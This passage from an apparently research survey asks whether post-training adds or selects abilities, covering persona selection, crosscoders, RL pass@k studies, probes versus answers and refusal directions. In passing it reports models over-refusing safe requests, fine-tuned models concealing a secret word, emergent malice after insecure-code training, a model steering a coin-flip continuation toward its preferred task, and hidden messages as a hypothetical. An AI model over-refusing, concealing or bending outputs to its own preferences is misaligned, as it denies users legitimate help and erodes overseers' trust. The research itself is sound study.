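If post-training adds so little information, perhaps it mostly selects among things the model can already do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea for an assistant's personality in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text, a base model has to model the people who write it and the characters who appear in it. The paper proposes that post-training selects and refines one such character, called the Assistant, and that this character's traits explain much of how an AI assistant behaves.

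They describe post-training as something like Bayesian updating. If $h$ is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, and training shows it giving the reply $y$ to the input $x$, then

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h).$$

Pretraining supplies the prior $P(h)$. Each training example then favours the characters who would have been likely to give that reply.

Suppose the chemistry developer's base model gives 90% probability to an Assistant who is nervous about any chemicals and 10% to one who objects only to causing harm. Both would refuse to explain how to make toxic gas, so training on any number of these refusals leaves the odds at 9 to 1, and the assistant will over-refuse. Suppose the developer then adds a safe question about storage, with a helpful answer that the first character would give 5% of the time and the second 95% of the time. This single example raises the probability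 of the second character from 10% to 68%, and another raises it to 98%.

As with the two features that always coincided, the prior determines the outcome until an example separates the candidates. But selecting a character could be much quicker than retraining a weak feature if pretraining supplied the right character. It probably did in this case, since a good chemistry teacher will discuss safe storage but won't help anyone make poison gas.

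Some of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from how training generalizes. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so. They also point to assistants that describe themselves as human. One that was running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

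Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its post-trained version. Emotion features also survive post-training, which Keeman takes as direct support for the persona selection model. But any theory on which post-training changes the network only slightly would predict this, whether or not the network represents characters. Marks and colleagues also cite a more specific finding, a direction in the model's activations that tracks how far it is behaving as the Assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

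### What would count against it?

Marks and colleagues say that the evidence could have contradicted the model. For example, the Assistant's internal representations might have been unrelated to those of characters in the training text. Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character, such as hiding messages in the digits of an answer, would also count against the model.

The persona selection model allows for odd mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, because an author who is bad at arithmetic will write characters who are bad at arithmetic. It also allows for new abilities. Post-training can teach a language model the syntax for calling a software tool, which on this account means the language model learns that the Assistant knows the syntax. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the persona selection model harder to refute.

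A reader made a stronger version of this complaint in the comments on the forum copy of *the persona selection model*. Models trained to write insecure code often become malicious in general, and the post explains this by saying that malicious people write such code. The reader replied that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, and that the theory could have explained the result just as well if the models had stayed harmless. One author answered that the training examples looked too blatant for carelessness, since about a sixth of them gave every user full access to a file for no reason. The reader found another case harder to dismiss, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The reader also suggested that new predictions would be more valuable than explanations of known results, and the author would presumably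 agree.

One of the post's own experiments rules out the extreme view that a post-trained model still only predicts text. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to set a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, and cut the message off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. Because the model was writing the user's words, a preference that belonged only to the Assistant should have had no effect. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or that the model itself has acquired the preferences.

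They are also unsure how much post-training can add. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect that much more post-training could create goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character, though they saw no clear sign of this during 2025.

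*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum essay, argues that large-scale RL strengthens the mechanisms that long chains of reasoning depend on, such as those for trying a different answer and comparing answers, and that these have little to do with character. It adds that the pretraining data contain no examples of a real superintelligence, so a model that became one would have to extrapolate its character, and might not do so the way a person would. A commenter replied that traits reinforced throughout training would probably persist, because the model would not suddenly have to extrapolate how a superintelligence behaves.

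### Counting new features

If post-training mainly selected from what was already there, the finished model should have few features of its own. Crosscoders offer a way to count them. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each input $x$, it calculates one list of feature strengths $f_j(x)$, most of them zero, and uses this list to reconstruct the activations of both models. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. A feature that helps to reconstruct only the chat model should have a direction of almost zero length in the base model. The usual score is

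$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

A feature's relative length score is 1 if only the chat model has the feature, 0 if only the base model has it, and 0.5 if its length is the same in both. Researchers count features that score above 0.9 as chat-only.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this method can badly overcount new features. The standard crosscoder keeps its list sparse by penalising each feature in proportion to its strength times the total length of its two directions. This causes two errors:

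- In *complete shrinkage*, a feature exists in both models but is weaker in the base model. The penalty then outweighs the small benefit of representing it there, and its base direction shrinks to zero.
- In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different features in the two models. One feature with directions of length 1 in both models costs as much as two features that each have length 1 in one model and 0 in the other. Nothing in the penalty favours the single shared feature, so the crosscoder may report one feature as lost and another as new when nothing has changed.

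To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated the scale at which each supposedly new feature best fit the base model's activations, $\beta^{\text{base}}$, and the chat model's, $\beta^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one. They ran the test separately on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed, to detect decoupling, and on the part it had missed, to detect shrinkage.

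Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B at a middle layer. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, most of which failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder that has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features across each batch of text. Under this rule, splitting a concept in two uses two places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test. According to Marks and colleagues, under 1% of the features in this work were specific to the chat model.

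These few features concern what chat training is meant to change. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, and is more than three times as active for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to how long an answer the user wants. Several relate to refusal and have different triggers. One is strongly active for a hostile remark about French people and inactive for a question about building a bomb. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

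Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with the chat model's usual ones. For the first few words of a reply, the half of the features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. So a small number of features can account for much of the change in how a reply begins. Over whole replies, however, the information the crosscoder missed mattered at least as much as what it captured.

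The number of new features therefore doesn't measure how much post-training adds. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether chat training created a feature or made an old one active in new situations. The refusal features might be new distinctions or new links from old distinctions to refusing. Marks and colleagues add that features from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of them and miss some of the new ones.

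### Features that crosscoders miss

Standard crosscoders can also undercount the features that fine-tuning adds. If fine-tuning changes only a narrow behaviour, the features involved are rarely active and contribute little to the total activations, so a crosscoder with limited capacity will represent common features that both models share instead.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) changes the training objective to correct for this. Its crosscoder must also predict the difference $b - a$, where $a$ and $b$ are activations from the base and fine-tuned models. It reserves 80% of its features for this prediction, and the shared features can't contribute to it. The training data include replies written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to find.

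Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including some that had learned false facts and some that had learned to conceal a secret word. In each case, they found features that changed the trained behaviour when used for steering. Earlier crosscoders didn't find features with comparable effects.

They also describe a test that addresses the gap left by Minder and colleagues. It steers the *base* model with a feature found after fine-tuning. If this produces the behaviour, the base model could already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning may only have made that direction active. Kassem and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this kind for broadly misaligned models, where the responsible directions exist before fine-tuning but become reliably active only afterward. The chemistry developer could run the same test on any refusal feature that seems new.

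### Can reinforcement learning teach a model to solve new problems?

The dispute over what post-training adds has been liveliest for RL with verifiable rewards. It turns largely on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on a single attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The success rate within $k$ attempts therefore measures how reliable a model is when $k$ is small, and what it can do at all when $k$ is large.

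*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL. According to the summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with hundreds of attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their RL versions could. This suggests that RL makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce, without expanding the set of problems it can solve.

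In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested whether base models really overtake their RL versions when both get many attempts. With the usual limits on answer length, the evidence narrowly met the statistical standard for only one of nine public RL models, and for none after a correction for testing several models. This was partly because of the length limit. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its RL version. Yang then used 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The base model overtook two 1.5-billion-parameter RL models, somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but there was no clear sign of this for two 7-billion-parameter models.

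Where base models did overtake RL models, it was because the RL models could no longer solve 2% to 3% of the problems that the base models could, and gave the same wrong answer to them every time. On average, RL improved performance even on hard problems. In Yang's example, a base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

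Other researchers have found that RL training brings both gains and losses. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a standard RL method lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that such losses hide gains in the overall score. Limiting training updates to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also found that training on hard problems can help a model solve new ones, but that the model forgets some easier ones.

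RL may still learn from a problem that the model fails eight times, because a later attempt may succeed, especially after the model has improved on related problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if every attempt fails, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. But a model with a 1% success rate on a problem will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. The same arithmetic weakens the test in *What Outcome RL Buys*, which counts a gain as new knowledge if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets them all wrong.

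Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by improving small steps that the base model can already do. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It will get all ten right about six times in a million, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 35% of the time. Measured by pass@256, this is a new ability, although RL added no new kind of step.

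Most of the evidence about representations suggests that post-training reuses what the model learned in pretraining. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports that RL is close to lazy learning, with the base model's features largely unchanged. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL improved arithmetic by changing the model's final outputs and barely changed its internal representations of reasoning errors. SFT may add more, since its examples can contain solutions that the model would never have produced. When Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method, the RL versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while the SFT version stayed ahead throughout.

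These results don't show a general limit on RL. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a long RL run that kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, while its gains on others levelled off. The survey attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the base model already suited the task.

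Refusal differs from a hard maths problem because a model can easily produce the correct response by chance. A model that refuses chemistry questions at random half the time will, in eight attempts at each question, almost certainly refuse a dangerous one at least once and answer a safe one at least once, without distinguishing between them. RL would therefore have plenty of correct responses to reinforce. But to see whether the base model already treats the two kinds of question differently, the developer should compare how often it refuses each kind, rather than check whether it ever responds correctly.

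## If a model represents a distinction, do its answers use it?

An assistant that refuses safe chemistry questions may still represent them differently from dangerous ones. To treat the two kinds differently, a model has to encode the difference in its activations and then use it to produce the right reply, a step called the readout. A linear probe tests only the encoding, because it relies on a weighted sum of activations that the model itself may never compute.

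A probe can score well without detecting the property it was meant to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that works by recognising particular words. A high score shows that the information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation.

When researchers compare probes with a model's own answers, the probe is often more accurate. *Structured but Silent* (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct label 920 queries by the capabilities they require. In 29.6% of cases, a probe got all three labels right and the model's answer didn't, while the reverse happened in 3.6%. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", where Anna is the one leaving. In a 14-billion-parameter model, a probe scored 1.000 and the model's answers scored 0.792. Applying the model's own output layer to its activations also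 gave 0.792, so the answer format didn't cause the gap.

There are exceptions. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tried to predict which ingredients a model would avoid in a dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, but the model's own answers were right 87.8% of the time, against a baseline of 77.4%.

### Relations that models encode but can't name

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) tested eight pretrained models on technical drawings. Each prompt listed the shapes in a sketch by type and coordinates, and the models had to name the relation between two of them, such as parallel, tangent or none. The score gives the eight options equal weight and penalises both misses and false alarms, so guessing scores about 0.125.

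Probes on the pretrained models scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Probes on untrained networks with the same architectures scored between 0.48 and 0.55, so pretraining added about 0.2. Pretraining added much less for a second property, whether a sketch has too few constraints, too many or just enough. Probes for that property scored 0.72 to 0.74 on pretrained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on untrained ones.

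When the models themselves had to name the relation between two shapes, they scored between 0.03 and 0.34, worse than the probes on untrained networks. Mistral-7B answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such biases raised the range only to 0.14–0.38.

This comparison somewhat favours the probes, which had learned from thousands of labelled pairs, while the models had been given no examples. Liang and colleagues therefore gave both the same 400 labelled pairs. The probes then scored 0.61 to 0.63, and three models fine-tuned on the pairs scored 0.64 to 0.70, so the gap had closed. But fine-tuning can change the features as well as the readout, so this result doesn't show that the original features were sufficient. Steering, which doesn't change the weights, was no more reliable than adding random directions.

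### Who wrote this text?

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether post-training improves or worsens the readout by comparing six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Each prompt contained a German text and the question of whether a human or an AI had written it. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

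The score for each text was the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". Laubrock summarised the scores with sensitivity, a measure from the psychology of perception:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC}).$$

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and $z$ converts this probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The AI text scores higher in 50% of pairs when $d'$ is 0, which is equivalent to guessing, in 76% when $d'$ is 1, and in 24% when $d'$ is $-1$. The table gives the median for each set of texts, with the range across the six models in brackets.

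| Texts | Probes | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.22 (−0.68 to −0.05) | −0.71 (−0.81 to 0.28) |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.03 (−0.36 to 0.60) | −0.21 (−1.01 to 0.07) |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.22 (−0.12 to 1.64) | −0.03 (−0.49 to 0.68) |

In 23 of the 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, which a badly placed threshold could explain. A negative $d'$ means that the model tended to prefer "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. A threshold can't cause this, because a general bias towards "human" lowers every text's score equally and leaves their order unchanged.

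On identical prompts, sensitivity fell after post-training in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change was $-0.34$ (95% confidence interval $-0.56$ to $-0.11$). A drop of that size would take a model from scoring the AI text higher in 50% of pairs, which is chance, to about 40%. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average change was $-0.29$, but sensitivity fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The decline is therefore an average and doesn't hold for each model and kind of text. Where developers had released intermediate checkpoints, most of the decline happened during SFT.

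The probes' success is limited evidence of what pretraining contributed, because wording alone was enough to separate the chat messages. A classifier that used only word frequencies did so better than the probes, with a $d'$ of 1.73. A probe on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 1.48. Compared with an untrained baseline, pretraining may therefore have added nothing to this distinction. Laubrock accepts that the study concerns the use of ordinary cues rather than any deep representation of authorship.

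The cues also changed between genres. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe fitted on the newspaper segments did worse than chance on the chat messages, with a $d'$ of about $-0.5$. A model with one fixed rule for spotting AI text could therefore do better than chance on one genre and worse than chance on another. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and difficult prose as signs of AI, although the AI chat messages contained more verbs than the students' did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but couldn't test this. Putting 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt helped most models, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons.

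Post-training also changed how the models used background information. Telling a model that 80% rather than 20% of the texts were by AI should ideally raise every score by $\ln 16$, or 2.77. The base models' scores rose by 6% to 51% of that amount. Scores from five of the six post-trained models rose by more than the full amount, partly because post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general.

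Larger models may have less trouble ranking the texts. In a pilot test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 14% of its own chat messages as AI-written, yet its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones in 69% to 90% of pairs, depending on the prompt. It missed its own messages mostly because its threshold for calling a message AI-written was too high.

### Post-training can also repair an answer

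Laubrock found the opposite effect with 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The models had to label each statement true or false. Probes on all six base models reached a $d'$ of 4.54, the largest the test could measure.

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
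| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Four base models answered badly despite the perfect probes, and post-training fixed most or all of the problem. (The two Gemma base models rarely used either answer word, so their values are less reliable.)

To see what had gone wrong, Laubrock fitted a probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, the probe tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a $d'$ of $-1.43$ and $-1.28$. The direction apparently tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe gave a $d'$ of 3.05 and 0.69. If the base models' answers followed this direction, that would explain their errors, but Laubrock didn't check this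 statement by statement.

Post-training made much less difference to answers about plain statements of assorted facts. OLMo 2's base model scored a $d'$ of 1.79 on these, close to the probe's 2.15, so post-training had little unused information to bring out.

### Where does the change happen?

In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at a text's tokens can't depend on a question that comes later. The information needed for the answer has to pass through the tokens after the text, namely the question and the cue "Answer:". If post-training changed only the readout, the difference between two checkpoints should appear at those later tokens.

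Laubrock tested this with *model stitching* and *activation patching*. Model stitching runs the lower layers of one checkpoint and passes the activations to the upper layers of another, which is possible because both checkpoints started from the same weights. Activation patching, in this study, copied activations between checkpoints at chosen tokens in one layer.

Stitching showed that the change in authorship judgements didn't come from the last layers. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a $d'$ of 0.43 before SFT and $-0.04$ after it. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model scored 0.59, and the opposite hybrid scored $-0.50$. Both scores fall outside the range between the original models' scores, so stitching itself affects the results. The hybrids behaved normally on Laubrock's control task, but that doesn't rule out such effects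 on authorship judgements, because the models were far better than chance at the control task.

Patching the base model's layer 16 activations into the SFT model gave a clearer result. Patching them at the question after the text raised the SFT model's $d'$ from $-0.04$ to 0.41, almost the base model's level, while patching them at the text itself barely changed it, to $-0.11$.

By layer 16, however, the later tokens' activations already contain a lot of information from the text, so Laubrock repeated the patching at twelve depths. The last column below gives the largest share of the change that the SFT model's text activations alone produced in the base model.

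| Judgement | Model | Layers that carry the change in stitching | Largest share from the text's own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Apertus | 3–8 | 46% |
| Authorship | OLMo 2 | 1–14 | None |
| Negation | Apertus | Mainly 9–16 | 23% |
| Negation | OLMo 2 | Mainly 9–16 | 82% |

In every case, the later tokens carried the change by the middle of the network, but the results differ in the lower layers. For negation in OLMo 2, SFT mostly changed how the model encodes the statement, and the base model's unmodified upper layers could use the new encoding. The same happened when the statement came before the question. The base model had encoded the truth of these statements in a form that a probe could use but its own later layers mostly couldn't. So even when a probe is perfectly accurate, the readout may not be the only problem.

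Probe transfer supported the same conclusion for authorship. Probes transferred between base and post-trained models with almost no loss at the text's tokens, but at the last token of the prompt they lost 0.7 to 1.9 of $d'$ on average in the upper third of the network. This partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for the representation of the text, but the changes in early layers went well beyond the format of the answer.

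### Two thousand examples can set the direction

The training data may explain why post-training helped with negation but made authorship judgements worse. Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether something was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This suggests that post-training improves a readout when the data contain valid examples of it. The search relied on word patterns, though, so it might have missed some examples.

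Laubrock tested this directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some versions adding about 2,000 judgements of whether German news articles were written by a human or an AI. The labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that more formal articles are AI-written, regardless of who actually wrote them. The table shows the $d'$ of the models' answers.

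| Test texts | No judgements added | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other articles from the same sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, although other AI models had written those texts. Fine-tuning on an unrelated yes-or-no judgement didn't help. On the chat messages, however, fine-tuning on the same correct labels pushed the answers below chance, even though a probe on the fine-tuned model still separated the messages with a $d'$ of 1.32.

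The likely reason is that the model had learned to use the cues for news. Laubrock fitted a probe to the base model's representations of news articles and applied it to the chat messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or letters alone predicted the answers less well. So fine-tuning seems to have connected the answers to a feature the base model already had, and they followed it even where it was misleading.

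The experiment doesn't explain the original decline. OLMo 2's official SFT lowered sensitivity on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but fine-tuning on a small sample of the same conversations didn't. The official SFT used nearly 50 times as many conversations and updated every weight, whereas the experiment trained only small add-on matrices. Laubrock didn't test which of these differences mattered.

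### An ability that appeared only after post-training

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, reported a result that seems to conflict with this decline. They showed a model one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. The chat version of Llama3-8b gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human-written one in 57% to 66% of cases on three datasets, and did no better than chance on a fourth. The base model was at chance on all four.

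They argue that the chat model learned to recognise its own style from exposure to its own outputs during post-training. The model didn't seem to rely on how predictable a text was, since its answers barely correlated with predictability. They also found a direction in its activations that they could use to make it claim or deny having written almost any text.

Laubrock points out that recognising one's own writing is a different task from recognising AI writing in general, but the two may be closer than that suggests. When Ackerman and Panickssery showed the chat model pairs of texts trimmed to equal length, it could still tell its own texts from human ones but had great difficulty telling its own from those of other AI models. It may have recognised the style of AI assistants rather than its own. If so, post-training improved the detection of AI text in one study and impaired it in another,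 perhaps because of differences in the models, the language or the training data. It is also unclear from the base model's answers, which were at chance, whether it lacks the distinction or doesn't use it.

### Harmfulness and refusal

For the chemistry developer, refusal should depend on whether a request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that post-trained models encode harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

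Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmless requests that the model would wrongly refuse lay closer to other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same requests lay closer to harmful ones that it refused. They conclude that a model can internally treat a request as harmless and still refuse it, so this kind of over-refusal is a failure to use a distinction that the model represents.

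Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so telling the two apart required another test. The researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and required the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

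This shows that the two directions do different things, but not that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact, because a push towards refusal would also favour words like "No". A reader of the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may just trigger words that express refusal. The forum version also reports that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do.

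In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the two directions at every layer of two instruction-tuned models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine peaked around layer 12 and fell in the late layers, between 20 and 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network and rose sharply only at layer 28. The strength of the separation varied in a comparison of five model families.

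Some of this separation may arise because the method takes the two directions from different tokens. Chua and colleagues also computed both directions over the same tokens, the first 32 of the reply. At layer 27, the cosine between the two directions was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. By the arithmetic for overlapping directions, even at 0.69 the smallest update that changes one without the other is only 38% longer than it would be with no overlap, so a developer should still be able to make such an update.

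Neither study examined base models, so neither shows that harmfulness directions come from pretraining. But separate directions would help explain why refusal directions transferred poorly from base models in Du and colleagues' experiments.

### Finding the step that failed

Suppose the chemistry developer's assistant refuses half of the safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. The refusal rate alone can't show whether pretraining is the cause. The developer could start by calculating $d'$ from the probability of refusal, with dangerous questions in place of AI texts. If $d'$ is high, the assistant already ranks the questions correctly but refuses too readily.

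If $d'$ is low, the next step is to fit probes on both the base model and the assistant, at the last token of the question as well as at the end of the prompt. There are three likely outcomes:

- If the probes fail on both models, the base model probably lacks the distinction in any simple form.
- If they work on the base model but not on the assistant, post-training has damaged the representation. In four of Laubrock's six model families, probes at the end of the prompt became less accurate after post-training on at least one set of texts.
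- If they work on both, the distinction is there but the assistant's refusals don't follow it. Post-training may have broken the connection or never made it.

Only the first outcome points to pretraining. In the last case, a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples might be enough, but they need to cover the kinds of question people will ask. If all the safe examples came from chemistry textbooks, the assistant might learn to treat formal wording as a sign of safety and still refuse a worried parent who asks which cleaning products to keep apart.

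## Which distinctions do large models blur, and what does it cost?

Large language models blur some distinctions that people draw easily. Several models rate a correct sentence as less grammatical when it describes something cruel, and many refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Either fault could begin in pretraining or post-training, or it could lie only in how the model's representations are turned into answers.

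### Three kinds of good

People call a kind deed, a well-formed sentence and an expensive watch "good" without confusing the three. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models also distinguish them. It used two sets of 68 sentences, both based on the same 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medication. The first set had four versions of each sentence, ranging from no grammatical errors to four or more. The second kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at one of four prices, such as a watch costing anything from $25 to $39,500.

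Volunteers rated the first set for morality or grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. The correlation between their average ratings on the two scales was only 0.05. For the second set, Cho and colleagues used retail prices as the standard for economic value instead of human ratings.

Moral content influenced the grammar ratings of 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. In Gemma 3 27B, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.40. Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". It gave 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water projects.

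Moral content influenced the economic ratings of 19 models, including two small closed ones, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Qwen2.5-7B's economic ratings correlated at 0.73 with morality and only 0.30 with the logarithm of the price. The model therefore gave an object a lower economic rating if it appeared beside a bad deed. But its moral ratings hardly varied with price or grammar, and they correlated at 0.97 with people's.

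To check whether the models were responding to pleasantness instead of morality, Cho and colleagues wrote new sentences about morally neutral events, such as taking a hot bath or finding a dead rat. With these sentences, the average correlation with grammar ratings across the 11 models fell from 0.37 to 0.18. But pleasantness still influenced the economic ratings of 8 of the 19 models, so the effect on those ratings may not be purely moral.

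### Does moral information interfere with the other ratings?

Cho and colleagues calculated a moral direction $m$ by subtracting a model's average activation on bad deeds from its average on good ones. Working one layer at a time, they then reversed each activation's component along this direction, replacing $x$ with $x - 2(x\cdot m)m$, where $m$ has length 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversal at the best layer raised the correlation between the model's economic ratings and prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's, and two other models behaved similarly.

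This is good evidence of interference, but the moral direction probably doesn't capture all the moral information. If it did, reversing it should have reversed the mistake, giving objects beside bad deeds higher ratings without making the ratings more accurate. The improvement suggests that the reversed component cancelled moral information the model carried elsewhere. Setting the component to zero, the more usual test, didn't work reliably.

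Changing the prompt also reduced the confusion. The table shows how many of the affected models still had a significant correlation with morality.

| Prompt | Grammar ratings | Economic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 19 |
| With example ratings | 10 | 16 |
| With a definition | 6 | 5 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 4 |

The definition equated economic value with the market price of the object in the sentence. In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding it lowered the correlation between economic and moral ratings from 0.89 to 0.01. The original prompt was about the economic value of the sentence, so a model might reasonably have rated the clean water project rather than the donor's shoes. Without human answers to the same question, we can't tell how much of the economic effect is a mistake.

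The grammar question was much clearer, so the grammar effect is better evidence of confusion. But step-by-step reasoning removed the effect in all 11 models. These models apparently had the distinction but did not use it when they answered immediately. Cho and colleagues worry that such confusion could distort decisions involving several kinds of value, but they tested only ratings.

### The blur in base models

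Base models are bad at giving numerical ratings, so Cho and colleagues compared only the activations of base and post-trained models. They measured how far each sentence's activations lay along the moral direction and along the grammatical or economic direction, then calculated the correlation between the two. All three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B) showed significant correlations for both the moral-grammatical and moral-economic pairs, so some of the entanglement begins in pretraining.

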